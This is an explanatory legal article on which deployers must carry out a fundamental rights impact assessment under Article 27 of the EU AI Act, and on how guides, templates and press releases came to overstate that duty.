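# The claim that every deployer under the EU AI Act must do a fundamental rights impact assessment

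## The claim and the legal terms it depends on

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI, places few or no requirements on most systems, and applies its strictest rules for permitted systems to those it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. Most of these rules apply to the companies that build the systems, but some apply to the organisations that use them, which the Act calls deployers. Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system. A FRIA is a written account of how the deployer's use of the system could affect people's rights and what the deployer will do if it causes harm.

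Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires only certain deployers of certain high-risk systems to do a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), though compliance guides, templates and news reports often wrongly state that every deployer must. In outline, the duty covers public bodies and private providers of public services, for most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and anyone who uses AI to score individuals' credit or to assess and price their life and health insurance. The European Commission's notice of 16 November 2026, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, also uses the phrase "certain deployers".

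The claim circulates in three versions, and they go wrong in different places.

At its broadest, the claim covers every deployer of any AI system. But Article 27 applies only to high-risk systems, and most AI systems pose limited or no risk, according to *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview page on the law. A travel agency that drafts its newsletter with a chatbot is a deployer, but it does not have to do a fundamental rights impact assessment.

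A more careful version of the claim covers every deployer of a high-risk system. Regulia's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA)* introduces the duty this way. A quick reader of the law could miss the error, because the heading of Article 27 refers to high-risk AI systems without qualification. The article's text limits the duty by both system and deployer. It excludes systems that are high-risk only because of product safety law and those that serve as safety components in critical infrastructure, whoever uses them. For most other high-risk systems, the duty depends on who the deployer is.

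The narrowest version, found in Secure Privacy's *FRIA Guide*, applies the duty to every deployer in one listed area, usually employment. This version is wrong only about which deployers are covered. Software that ranks CVs is high-risk, and a city council that uses it to hire staff will have to do a FRIA, but a private clothing retailer that uses it for the same purpose will not. The version is tempting because it is true for credit scoring and for life and health insurance, where Article 27 covers every deployer.

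### Providers and deployers

Article 3 of the Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the system. It defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change either definition.

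"Deployer" is a very broad term. The definition has no minimum size, so it covers both sole traders and ministries, and under Article 2 the Act also applies to deployers outside the EU if the output of their system is used inside it. This breadth is one reason to be suspicious of any claim that "all deployers must" do something.

One organisation can be both provider and deployer. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a bank that builds its own credit-scoring model and runs it under its own name has both sets of duties. The FRIA is a deployer's duty, so if a software firm sells a benefits system to a ministry, the ministry does the FRIA. The firm must supply the information about the system that Article 13 requires, and the ministry must take that information into account.

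### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 makes a system high-risk in either of two ways, and only one of them matters for Article 27.

Article 6(1) applies when an AI system is a product covered by the EU product safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to check the product before sale. Annex I covers toys, lifts and medical devices, among other things. The European Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery.

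Article 27(1) refers to systems under Article 6(2), which covers the uses listed in Annex III, and does not mention Article 6(1). So a public hospital, though it is the kind of deployer Article 27 covers, does not have to do a FRIA for a surgical robot that is high-risk only as a medical device. It would have to do one for a system that sorts emergency patients by urgency, because Annex III lists that use.

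The amending law of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the meaning of "safety component" because the old definition was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk, according to Recital 7 of the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Systems used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation no longer count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The change matters a good deal to manufacturers but has almost no bearing on FRIAs, because the term is used to determine whether systems are high-risk under Article 6(1) and the critical infrastructure heading of Annex III, and Article 27 leaves out both.

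Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education and vocational training; employment, including the management of workers; essential private and public services and benefits; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and the administration of justice and democratic processes.

To be high-risk under one of these headings, a system must match a use listed beneath it, not just be used in the field the heading names. The uses listed under employment are recruitment and selection; decisions on the terms of work, promotion and dismissal; the allocation of tasks based on behaviour or personal traits; and the monitoring and evaluation of workers. They don't include an AI tool that answers staff questions about the holiday policy. Some entries also have exclusions. The entry for credit scoring excludes the detection of financial fraud, and the entry for remote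 biometric identification excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be.

Even a system that does match a listed use can escape, under Article 6(3), if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. One way to meet that test is for the system to have no material influence on the outcome of a decision. The exception is open only to systems that do one of four things:

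- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type;
- improve the result of work a person has already finished, such as tidying the language of a report;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare the ground for an assessment, for instance by translating the papers in a file.

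A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the exception never applies to it. Profiling, a term the Act borrows from EU data protection law, means the automated use of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as performance at work, financial situation or reliability. A tool that scores applicants is therefore high-risk even if it only prepares a shortlist for a human manager. Much of the AI used in hiring and lending evaluates individuals, so the exception is narrower in those fields than its four conditions suggest.

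The provider is the first to decide whether a listed system is high-risk. Under Article 6(4), a provider that considers a listed system not to be high-risk must document its assessment before the system goes on the market and give the documents to the national authorities on request. If the assessment is right, no deployer has to do a FRIA for that system, but if it is wrong, the system is still high-risk in law. A public body that buys a listed system described as exempt therefore has reason to ask for the provider's assessment.

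### What a FRIA contains

Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, an advisory note for researchers that the Commission published without making it official guidance, traces this kind of assessment back to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The version in the AI Act is fairly short. Article 27(1) lists six elements, and they are easier to follow with a case in mind. Suppose a city welfare office plans to use an AI system that evaluates applications for housing benefit. Its FRIA has to set out:

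- (a) how the office handles applications and where the system comes into that process, in line with the purpose the provider intended;
- (b) over what period the office means to use the system, and how often;
- (c) which kinds of people the system is likely to affect in this setting, which would include applicants and probably the families who live with them;
- (d) the specific risks of harm to those people, given what the provider has disclosed about the system, for example that it misjudges applicants with irregular earnings;
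- (e) how human oversight will work under the provider's instructions, such as which caseworker checks the output;
- (f) what the office will do if the harm occurs, including who is responsible internally and how an applicant can complain.

Most of this is description and planning. Only element (d) calls for a real judgement about harm. Article 27 sets no level of risk above which the office must give up the system, and the office does not need anyone's approval of its FRIA. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from the Spanish consumer confederation CECU, objects to these "minimal procedural safeguards".

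The duty applies to the first use of the system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on a FRIA it has done before or on an existing impact assessment by the provider. There is no fixed schedule for review after that, but the deployer must update the information if it considers, while using the system, that any of the six elements has changed or is out of date. A welfare office that extended its system from new applications to existing claimants would have to revise at least elements (a) and (c).

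The deployer must also notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, of the results by submitting a completed template. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the Act, has to produce this template, which is still a draft. The Commission opened it for comment until 15 January 2027, together with an explanatory notice that covers, among other things, which deployers must do a FRIA. It plans an online version once the text is final. Deployers may be exempt from notifying where an authority has allowed a system into use before its normal conformity checks, for exceptional reasons such as public security.

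Article 99(4) sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for a list of breaches. The list includes deployers' general duties under Article 26 and the transparency duties in Article 50, but not Article 27, which requires the FRIA, as the text in Osborne Clarke shows. Penalties for skipping a FRIA therefore fall under the general rule in Article 99(1), under which each Member State lays down penalties for any infringement of the Act.

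People often confuse the FRIA with the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Article 35 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, requires an organisation to do a DPIA before it processes personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. This applies with or without AI, and to private companies as much as to public bodies. The clothing retailer with the CV-ranking software may well have to do a DPIA, then, even though it doesn't have to do a FRIA. An organisation that has to do both may reuse parts of its DPIA in the FRIA.

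### When the duty applies

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply in stages. Article 27 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and guides written before that summer, such as CECU's, give that date, which was correct at the time. The Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the deadline, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those under Article 6(1). Only the December 2027 date applies to FRIAs. According to Recital 2 of the Omnibus, technical standards and national authorities' preparations were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

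The postponement did not change who must do a FRIA. Paragraphs 1 to 3 of Article 27 are the same in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, which has the wording from before July 2026, and in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 27 AI Act Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, which has the current wording. The amendments to the article are in paragraphs 4 and 5 and concern the link with the DPIA.

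As of December 2026, Article 27 does not yet bind any deployer, but one small group already needs a FRIA under Article 5. That article bans the police from using live facial recognition and similar techniques to identify people in public places, with narrow exceptions that a Member State may choose to allow. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(2) has allowed a police force to get authorisation for such use only if it has completed a FRIA as Article 27 provides.

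Not every covered deployer will have to act on 2 December 2027. Under Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the high-risk rules begin to apply, the Act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. A lender whose credit-scoring system is in use before that date, and does not change significantly afterwards, would owe no FRIA for it. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A FRIA is due before first use, but some of these systems will have been in use for years by 2030. Neither article specifies how the two requirements fit together, so it is unclear what the 2030 deadline means for a FRIA.

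## Which deployers Article 27 covers

The first sentence of Article 27(1) sets out who must do a FRIA. It is long, so it is easiest to follow in pieces.

Article 27 requires an assessment only for high-risk systems "referred to in Article 6(2)", which means the uses listed in Annex III. It exempts systems intended for use in critical infrastructure, the area listed in point 2 of Annex III. Both limits come before any mention of deployers in the text, so they apply to every deployer.

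Article 27(1) covers two groups of deployers. The first is those that "are bodies governed by public law, or are private entities providing public services". The second is those that deploy a system listed under point 5(b) or 5(c) of Annex III, which cover credit scoring and life and health insurance. Article 27(1) joins the groups with "and" but repeats the word "deployers" after it, so a deployer has to belong to only one of them. For example, a private lender does not also have to be a public body.

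Deployers in the first group are covered because of who they are, so a council must do a FRIA for hiring software, benefits software and almost any other listed system. The second group depends on what the system does, so any private company that uses AI to score people's credit must do a FRIA, but only for that system.

A bank that scores borrowers with AI, and so deploys a point 5(b) system, probably doesn't have to assess its recruitment software as well. Read very literally, Article 27 could require this, because deployers of point 5(b) systems must do an assessment before deploying "a high-risk AI system", which could include recruitment software. But the bank's duty over its hiring software would then depend on whether it also uses AI for loans, for no evident reason. The Act's preamble also counts against this reading. In the passage on the European Commission's *Recital 96* page,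 deployers of the listed systems do the assessment before "putting it into use", and "it" most naturally means the listed system.

Some law firms have described the scope correctly. Timelex's *Unlocking Ethical AI* says that the duty does not apply to all deployers of high-risk systems, and Freshfields says it covers only certain groups of deployers of specific systems.

### The test in order

A deployer can work through the sentence as four questions:

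1. Is the system high-risk under Article 6(2)? It must match a use listed in Annex III and must not escape through the exception in Article 6(3). If it fails either condition, there is no FRIA to do.
2. Is the system intended for use in critical infrastructure, under point 2 of Annex III? If so, there is again no FRIA to do.
3. Does the system fall under point 5(b) or 5(c)? If so, the deployer must do a FRIA, whoever it is.
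4. If not, is the deployer a body governed by public law or a private entity providing public services? It must do a FRIA only if the answer is yes.

Article 27 mentions the type of deployer before credit and insurance. The list above reverses that order because question 3 is usually easier to answer, and a yes to it makes question 4 unnecessary.

Question 1 can take the most work. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on it, with examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, by 2 February 2026. It missed that date and released a draft for consultation on 19 May, as Duball reported for the privacy professionals' association IAPP in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

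An organisation cannot answer any of the four questions by working out whether it needs a DPIA. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a single form for both assessments, sensibly has separate sections on the need for a DPIA and the need for a FRIA.

### Credit scoring and life and health insurance

Point 5(b) covers AI systems intended to "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score". It excludes systems used to detect financial fraud.

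A natural person is a human being, not a company. A bank that uses AI to decide whether a limited company can repay a loan is therefore not covered by point 5(b), but it would be covered if the system also scored the director who guarantees the loan.

Point 5(b) is not limited to banks, and Recital 96 mentions "banking or insurance entities" only as examples. A clothing retailer must do a FRIA if it uses AI to score customers' creditworthiness before letting them pay in instalments, and so must a phone company that does the same before giving people a contract. Private companies are probably most likely to miss the duty in cases like these, since a retailer that has correctly learned that its hiring software needs no FRIA may not think to check its credit scoring.

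Point 5(c) covers systems intended for "risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons" in life and health insurance. It does not mention motor, home or travel insurance. It also does not cover every use of AI by a life or health insurer. For example, a system that only sorts incoming claims by type is not covered, because it does not assess a customer's risk or set a price.

### Public bodies and private providers of public services

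Article 3 of the Act, which holds the definitions, defines neither kind of deployer in the first group.

Ministries, city councils, police forces and state universities are plainly "bodies governed by public law" under Article 27. It is less clear whether the category includes a company that a city owns but runs on commercial lines. EU procurement law defines the same term by whether a body serves the general interest and whether the state mostly finances or controls it. But Article 27 does not refer to that definition, and applying it strictly would leave out ministries, because procurement law lists state and local authorities separately.

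The phrase "private entities providing public services" is harder to interpret. According to Recital 96, private entities may also provide services that are important for individuals and "of public nature". The recital links these entities to tasks in the public interest, in areas "such as" education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice. The words "such as" leave the list open. A recital helps courts interpret an article, but it cannot create a duty by itself.

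Article 27's rule for private entities that provide public services can be read in at least two ways. A narrow reading covers a private entity only if a public authority has given it the task, through a contract, a licence or public funding. A charity that runs a homeless shelter for a city would be covered, but a clinic that treats only paying patients might not be. A broad reading would cover both, because the nature of the service is enough.

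The broad reading fits the recital somewhat better, because the recital describes the service and its importance to people and does not mention contracts or funding. But the broad reading has no obvious limit. The recital lists housing, and it is hard to believe that everyone who lets out a flat provides a public service. The word "linked" also suggests a connection to the state's own tasks beyond working in the same field.

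A service cannot count as a public service just because it is important to the public. Most people need a bank account, yet Recital 96 uses banks and insurers as examples of the second group, deployers covered because of the system they use. If banking were already a public service, banks would have to do a FRIA for credit scoring anyway, and point 5(b) would add much less to the article. The heading of point 5 in Annex III also distinguishes essential private services from essential public ones.

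Article 27 is also difficult to apply to companies that do several things. Suppose a firm runs a job centre for the state, also cleans offices for private clients, and uses AI to hire the cleaners. Taken literally, Article 27 requires a FRIA, because the firm is a private entity that provides a public service and the hiring software is a listed system. The system does not have to be connected to the public service. The firm could reply that the duty exists to protect people who depend on public services, and that applicants for cleaning jobs are in the same position as applicants anywhere else. But a city council owes a FRIA for its hiring software, even though its applicants are in that position too.

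The unclear phrase matters mainly for private organisations that use listed systems in education, employment, biometrics or emergency care. Question 4 does not arise for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, and most of the listed uses in law enforcement, migration and the courts belong to public authorities or those acting on their behalf.

Whether a service is public sometimes makes no difference, even in a field the recital names, such as housing. Annex III does not list tenant selection as such. A private landlord who uses AI to score applicants' creditworthiness comes under point 5(b) whether or not housing is a public service. A landlord who uses AI only to match applicants to flats by size and location is not using a listed system, so there is nothing to assess under Article 27.

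The European Commission's draft explanatory notice of 16 November 2026 covers which deployers must do a FRIA, when they must do it, and how the duty relates to the provider's duties. The AI Office drew up the FRIA template with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. It invited deployers that will have to do a FRIA to volunteer by 4 December to try the template on one of their own systems. The notice is still a draft, so a private school or clinic cannot yet treat its position as settled. Even a final notice would not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice of the EU has the final say on what Article 27 means.

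### Ten cases

The table applies the test to ten cases. In each case, the system first reaches the market after 2 December 2027, when the duty begins to apply.

| Deployer and use | FRIA? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A clothing retailer ranks CVs | No | The use is listed (point 4(a)), but the retailer is neither a public body nor a provider of public services |
| A city council ranks CVs with the same tool | Yes | The council is a body governed by public law |
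| A private bank ranks CVs | Almost certainly not | The use falls under point 4(a), not 5(b), and banking is probably not a public service |
| The same bank scores people applying for loans | Yes | Point 5(b) |
| The same bank detects payment fraud | No | The fraud exception in point 5(b) |
| A motor insurer prices policies | No | Point 5(c) covers only life and health insurance |
| A health insurer prices individual policies | Yes | Point 5(c) |
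| A private school selects pupils, or a private hospital sorts emergency patients | Probably | The uses are listed (points 3(a) and 5(d)), and the school or hospital probably provides a public service |
| A water utility runs an AI safety component in its supply network | No | The exception for point 2 |
| A public hospital uses AI in a medical device that is high-risk only under Article 6(1) | No | Article 27 covers only systems under Article 6(2) |

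Eight of the answers are certain. The other two, on the bank's CVs and on the private school or hospital, depend on what counts as a private entity providing public services.

The conclusion about the bank is the safer of the two. It might differ for a state-owned bank, because such a bank could be a body governed by public law.

The school and the hospital probably provide public services, because the recital names both education and healthcare. The case is strongest for a school that teaches the compulsory curriculum or a hospital that treats publicly insured patients, and weaker for a commercial coding course that uses AI to choose its students. The course's admissions system may well be high-risk, because point 3 of Annex III extends to vocational training institutions at all levels, but whether the company provides a public service will be unclear until the Commission or a court gives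 an answer.

A school or hospital in the first group must do a FRIA for more than the listed systems it uses to teach or treat people. A private hospital in this group that uses AI to rank applicants for a job in its accounts department is using a listed system, so it would need a FRIA. Its diagnostic software may not appear in Annex III. This happens because the test starts with who the deployer is, though the result is odd if one thinks of the FRIA as a safeguard for patients.

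The exception for fraud detection is certain to apply only if the system does nothing else. If the bank also used the output to judge whether applicants are likely to repay, the system would be evaluating creditworthiness, and the bank would find it hard to rely on the exception.

Annex III does not list motor insurance pricing, so that case ends at question 1. The insurer could still have to do a FRIA for another AI system, such as one that scores the credit of customers who want to pay their premium monthly.

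The water utility's exemption depends on the system it uses, not on its line of business. If it uses AI to score customers' credit, it must do a FRIA under point 5(b). A utility that uses AI to rank CVs must do one if it is part of the city administration. A private utility that does so is a borderline case, because water supply is a public service in the ordinary sense but is not among the recital's examples.

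The word "only" matters in the medical device case because a single product can be high-risk by both routes. If the device also triaged emergency patients, the hospital would have to do a FRIA for it.

### Systems already on the market

Article 111(2) exempts older systems whose design does not change significantly. The cut-off for counting as an older system was originally 2 August 2026. The July 2026 amendment changed it to the date on which the high-risk rules apply, as Osborne Clarke's text shows, so postponing those rules also postponed the cut-off. A credit-scoring system launched in spring 2027 would have been new under the old wording but counts as older under the current wording.

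The cut-off depends on when the system reached the market, which may be long before a deployer starts using it. A lender that first licenses a scoring product in 2028 could argue that it owes no FRIA because the provider was already selling the same product in 2026 and has not significantly changed its design since. The lender would want the provider to confirm in writing when the product went on sale and what has changed.

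Whether a change is significant can be hard to determine. Under Recital 177 of the Act, a significant change is equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines that as a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Turning a tool for scoring credit card customers into one for pricing life insurance would surely qualify. Retraining the same tool on newer data is harder to classify, particularly because an older system may never have gone through a conformity assessment under the Act.

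The August 2030 deadline, by which even unchanged systems must comply, applies only to those "intended to be used by public authorities". That phrase is narrower than the first group in Article 27, so a private school that must do a FRIA for new systems would not seem to need one for an old, unchanged admissions system, even after the deadline. There is also some doubt about whether the deadline covers ordinary commercial software used by public authorities. Under Article 3, a system's intended purpose depends on what its provider specifies. A council using a CV-ranking tool marketed to employers in general might therefore argue that the provider did not intend it for public authorities in particular. That argument would defeat much of the purpose of the deadline, and a council would be taking a risk by relying on it.

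Article 111(1) sets a separate deadline for AI components of the EU's large-scale IT systems, such as its shared databases on visas and borders. Components that were on the market or in service before 2 August 2027 must comply by 31 December 2030.

A deployer that must do a FRIA may be able to rely on earlier assessments, which Article 27(2) allows "in similar cases". The Act does not define "similar". A bank that has assessed a scoring model for car loans could probably reuse much of that work when it adopts the model for furniture loans, but less of it for mortgages, where the applicants and the consequences of a refusal differ.

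The wording also does not require the earlier FRIA to be the deployer's own, so ten small councils that buy the same benefits system could arguably share one assessment. Each council would still have to adapt it, because a FRIA must describe the deployer's own processes and the people its use of the system is likely to affect. A provider's assessment would need adapting for the same reason. Relying on earlier work makes the FRIA quicker to do, but Article 27 still applies to the deployer.

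## How the duty came to be overstated

The claim that every deployer of a high-risk system must do a FRIA is close to what the European Parliament proposed in June 2023. Parliament and the member states' governments later agreed on a narrower duty. The governments' announcement of that deal left out the limits, as have some guides and templates that companies have published since.

### Parliament's draft and the final text

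The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no FRIA. It required deployers of high-risk systems, which it called "users", to use the provider's information when they did a DPIA. The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate laws, did not add a FRIA when it settled its position in December 2022. It preferred to rely on the GDPR, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Presidency of EU Council sounds out Member States*.

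Parliament introduced the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) on 14 June 2023, as Article 29a of its amended text. Under that article, "deployers shall conduct an assessment of the systems' impact" before putting into use any high-risk system "as defined in Article 6(2)", except in critical infrastructure. The article didn't limit the duty to particular kinds of deployers, so a clothing retailer with CV-ranking software would have had to do a FRIA, just like a city council.

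Under this draft, the narrowest of the three versions of the claim, which covers only employment, would therefore have been right. The version about all high-risk systems would have been wrong only about critical infrastructure and product safety.

Article 29a was also more demanding than Article 27 in what it asked deployers to do:

| | Parliament's Article 29a (June 2023) | Article 27 as adopted |
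|---|---|---|
| Deployers | All | Public bodies and private providers of public services; all deployers for credit scoring and for life and health insurance |
| Areas of Annex III | All except critical infrastructure | All except critical infrastructure |
| Legality | Deployer verifies that the use complies with fundamental rights law | Not among the required elements |
| Environment | Deployer assesses foreseeable harm to it | Not among the required elements |
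| No workable plan to reduce the harm | Deployer must not use the system | No such rule |
| Outside views | Six weeks for equality bodies and others to respond; optional for small and medium-sized firms | No duty to consult, though Recital 96 encourages it |
| Changes during use | A new FRIA | An update of the information |

Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiated the final law in meetings known as trilogues. Early on, the Council seemed ready to accept some kind of FRIA. Agence Europe expected Spain, which chaired the Council from July 2023, to suggest moving towards Parliament's text without the six-week consultation. Agence Europe's *Under ‘AI Act’, Council of the EU could accept European Parliament’s request* reported that on 10 July the Spanish presidency asked the other governments whether they could be flexible. A note from the Council of the EU (2023) listed the FRIA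 as one of two topics for political agreement on 18 July. The negotiators did not settle it that summer, and a November note from the Council of the EU (2023) still listed it among twelve topics for the fifth trilogue.

By November the dispute had extended to who would have to do a FRIA. In *Ensuring strong equality and fundamental rights safeguards in the political agreement* (2023), Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of national equality bodies and human rights institutions, opposed compromises that would "limit this obligation only to the public sector". They argued that private companies are a major source of violations, and that people's protection would depend on who used a system. They also had a practical reason to object, because equality bodies enforce the law against organisations that use AI and need evidence of its effects that is hard to get from outside those organisations.

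Others had feared a weaker FRIA for some time. In September, ANSA (2023) reported, more than 150 professors called for a mandatory assessment for "both public and private institutions". The next day more than sixty civil society organisations made their own appeal, covered in Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, some sixty organisations call for mandatory impact assessments*. An October letter published by Amnesty International (2023) urged Parliament's negotiators to resist attempts to weaken FRIAs.

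Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, attributes the narrower scope to pressure from the Council and the Commission during the negotiations. He also reports an argument made during the drafting that the GDPR's data protection impact assessment already made a FRIA superfluous. That argument fits the Council's original preference for the GDPR, but it is an argument against having a FRIA at all, so it doesn't explain why the negotiators kept the duty for a local council's hiring software and dropped it for a retailer's.

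The resulting duty was wider than the public-sector duty that Equinet and ENNHRI had feared, because it included private providers of public services, credit scoring, and life and health insurance. In the compromise text, the article was still numbered 29a and covered "private operators providing public services" (Algolia's online copy, *Article 29a*).

The word "operators" also caused confusion for a short time, because the Act uses it for providers, importers and distributors as well as deployers. In March 2024 the law blog Technology's Legal Edge concluded that all of these would have to do FRIAs if they provided public services. That conclusion no longer holds, because the adopted Act says "private entities" instead and makes clear that they must be deployers. The blog also read "public services" to include banking and postal services, but the separate mention of credit scoring counts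 against that reading.

### The press releases

Parliament and the Council reached their deal on 9 December 2023. The Council of the EU's press release of that day, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), lists an "obligation for deployers of high-risk AI systems" to do a FRIA among the main new elements. This is the second version of the claim, and nothing else in the release corrects it. A later passage describes deployers doing the assessment before putting a system on the market, a step that providers normally take.

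The Council had an excuse for being brief, since officials still had to finish the text, but the limits seem to have been part of the political deal. *EU AI Act Agreed*, a law-firm note on JD Supra, describes a duty on "public sector bodies and some financial services companies". This omits private providers of public services but is much closer to the final law than the Council's summary. On 2 February 2024 the Council updated its release to add the compromise text, which contained the limits, but did not correct the summary that omitted them.

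Parliament announced the same deal differently. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* credits the negotiators with securing a mandatory FRIA "applicable also to the insurance and banking sectors". This wording doesn't state that all deployers are covered, but it doesn't specify which ones are. A reader could take it to mean a general duty that applies even to banks, or a limited one that the negotiators had extended to banks. It is also too broad about the two sectors, because Article 27 names particular uses of AI in them and leaves out, for example, motor insurance. The emphasis on banks and insurers suggests that Parliament's side had wanted them included.

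The Council's version spread almost word for word. The technology news site Silicon Canals reprinted the line about deployers, changing little more than "prior to" to "before". *Agreement reached on Artificial Intelligence Act*, an article by SwissCore, the Brussels liaison office for Swiss research, changed "rights" to "human rights". Neither article added the missing limit on the obligation. CISAC, an international confederation of authors' societies, republished the release in full, and the Italian site Key4biz also carried the Council's text.

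When the Council gave the Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, its news release limited the duty to "some entities providing public services", according to the copy in ERTICO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) act*. This was too narrow because it omitted credit scoring and insurance, so a private lender that relied on it would have wrongly concluded that it had no assessment to do. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted AI Act including quality of service requirements*, a summary of the same vote, mistakenly assigns the duty to "providers" instead of deployers.

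### Guides and templates

A few pages picked out for their mistakes are not a sample. They show that the error exists, not how common it is.

Microsoft's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) Template* makes the second version of the claim. It is part of the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, which helps organisations control AI agents, and it cites Article 27 as the source of the requirement. Under "Who completes this", it lists "Deployers of high-risk AI systems", and nothing on the page narrows that group. The form has a tick box for each of the eight areas of Annex III, including critical infrastructure, where no deployer has to do a FRIA. The template does advise organisations to consult lawyers, and a company could use it for a voluntary assessment. But the instructions say the assessment "must be completed", so a water company that followed them would do work that Article 27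 does not require.

Compliance Kit's *FRIA Template for Annex III, 4 (Employment AI)* makes the narrowest version of the claim, limited to employment. It calls the FRIA mandatory for deployers of high-risk employment AI and identifies the deployer as "you as the employer". The rest of the page repeats the mistake. Its summary says deployers of employment AI produce a FRIA before going live, and its answers to common questions do not distinguish public employers from private ones.

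The same template requires a new evaluation every quarter, and Microsoft's requires one at least once a year, although Article 27 sets no fixed schedule. Both also tell deployers to keep the assessment for five years after the system's life ends, which Article 27 does not require. These may be sensible practices, but a reader who takes either template for a summary of the law will overestimate both who has to do a FRIA and how much work it is.

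Secure Privacy's guide opens with an organisation that has used AI to screen job applicants for 18 months. The guide says the organisation must do a FRIA from August 2026 because it deploys a high-risk system "in employment and similar domains". That could be right for a city council, but the example isn't limited to organisations of that kind. A FRIA is also due before first use, and this tool is already in use. Even when August 2026 was the deadline, the Act's rules for older systems would have exempted a private employer unless the tool's design changed significantly.

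The law firm A&O Shearman's article *Zooming in on AI* begins with the statement that "companies deploying high-risk" AI systems must prepare to do FRIAs, which is again the second version. A few paragraphs later, it attributes the duty to "specific deployers" and correctly sets out both groups and the exception for critical infrastructure. Someone who reads only the introduction, or sees it quoted, will therefore get the wrong answer.

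Taylor Wessing, another law firm, made a smaller mistake in a 2024 summary of deployers' obligations. The summary correctly limits the duty to public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of certain financial systems. But it includes systems that "detect fraud" among the financial systems, although the Act expressly excludes them from the entry on credit scoring. A bank that used the summary as a checklist might do an unnecessary FRIA for its payment fraud software.

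Accurate summaries were available early. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #6* appeared on 5 June 2024, before the Act entered into force. Its introduction limits the duty to "certain deployers", and it then describes both groups and the infrastructure exception. It is no longer than many of the guides that get the scope wrong.

### Why the error persists

The overstatement may come from earlier drafts of the Act. In June 2023, the civil society group ECNL correctly wrote in *Big win for fundamental rights* that Parliament's text "obliges companies and public institutions" to assess high-risk systems. In November, Wolters Kluwer's *A deeper look into the EU AI Act trilogues* described the assessment in Parliament's draft as one for "deployers of high-risk AI systems". Both pages describe the draft and mislead only readers who take them as descriptions of the final law.

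In one documented case, a company added a note to an article written before the Act was final. *Brussels Privacy Hub and Over 100 Academics Sign Appeal* (Werner, 2023) reported on the professors' campaign during the negotiations. In May 2025 its publisher, the AI auditing company BABL AI, added a note at the top announcing that the Act was in force "and with it come requirements for fundamental rights impact assessments", and inviting readers to get in touch. The note did not mention that the final duty was narrower than the one the professors had supported, or that it did not yet apply.

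It is harder to show that the mistaken templates descend from Parliament's draft. Some of their contents resemble it. Microsoft's form has a section for consulting affected communities and workers' representatives, and Compliance Kit calls for a new FRIA after any material change, whereas Article 27 requires only an update. But good practice in impact assessment would explain these features equally well. Compliance Kit's page also takes account of the 2025 proposal to postpone the high-risk rules, so whoever maintained it was not relying only on 2023 material.

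The heading of Article 27, "Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems", may have helped to preserve the error. Parliament's Article 29a had the same heading, which suited it because the duty there fell on nearly all deployers of listed systems. The negotiators narrowed the article but kept the heading, so anyone who works from the Act's table of contents will see no limit on which deployers the duty covers. Whether this misled any particular author is a guess.

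The comparison with the DPIA probably misleads people too. According to Freshfields, the DPIA seems to have inspired the FRIA, and the two have similar names and contents. Privacy teams often handle both and might naturally expect the FRIA to bind private companies as widely as the DPIA does. A&O Shearman observes that deployers who must do a FRIA are also likely to need a DPIA. However, deployers who need a DPIA will not necessarily need a FRIA. This explanation is an inference, because none of the mistaken pages contains this reasoning.

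Commercial interest could play a part, since companies selling compliance help have more potential customers if the duty applies to every deployer. Compliance Kit's page links to a product, and BABL AI's note is openly an advertisement. But commercial interest can't be the whole explanation, because law firms also sell advice on the Act and several describe the duty's scope correctly.

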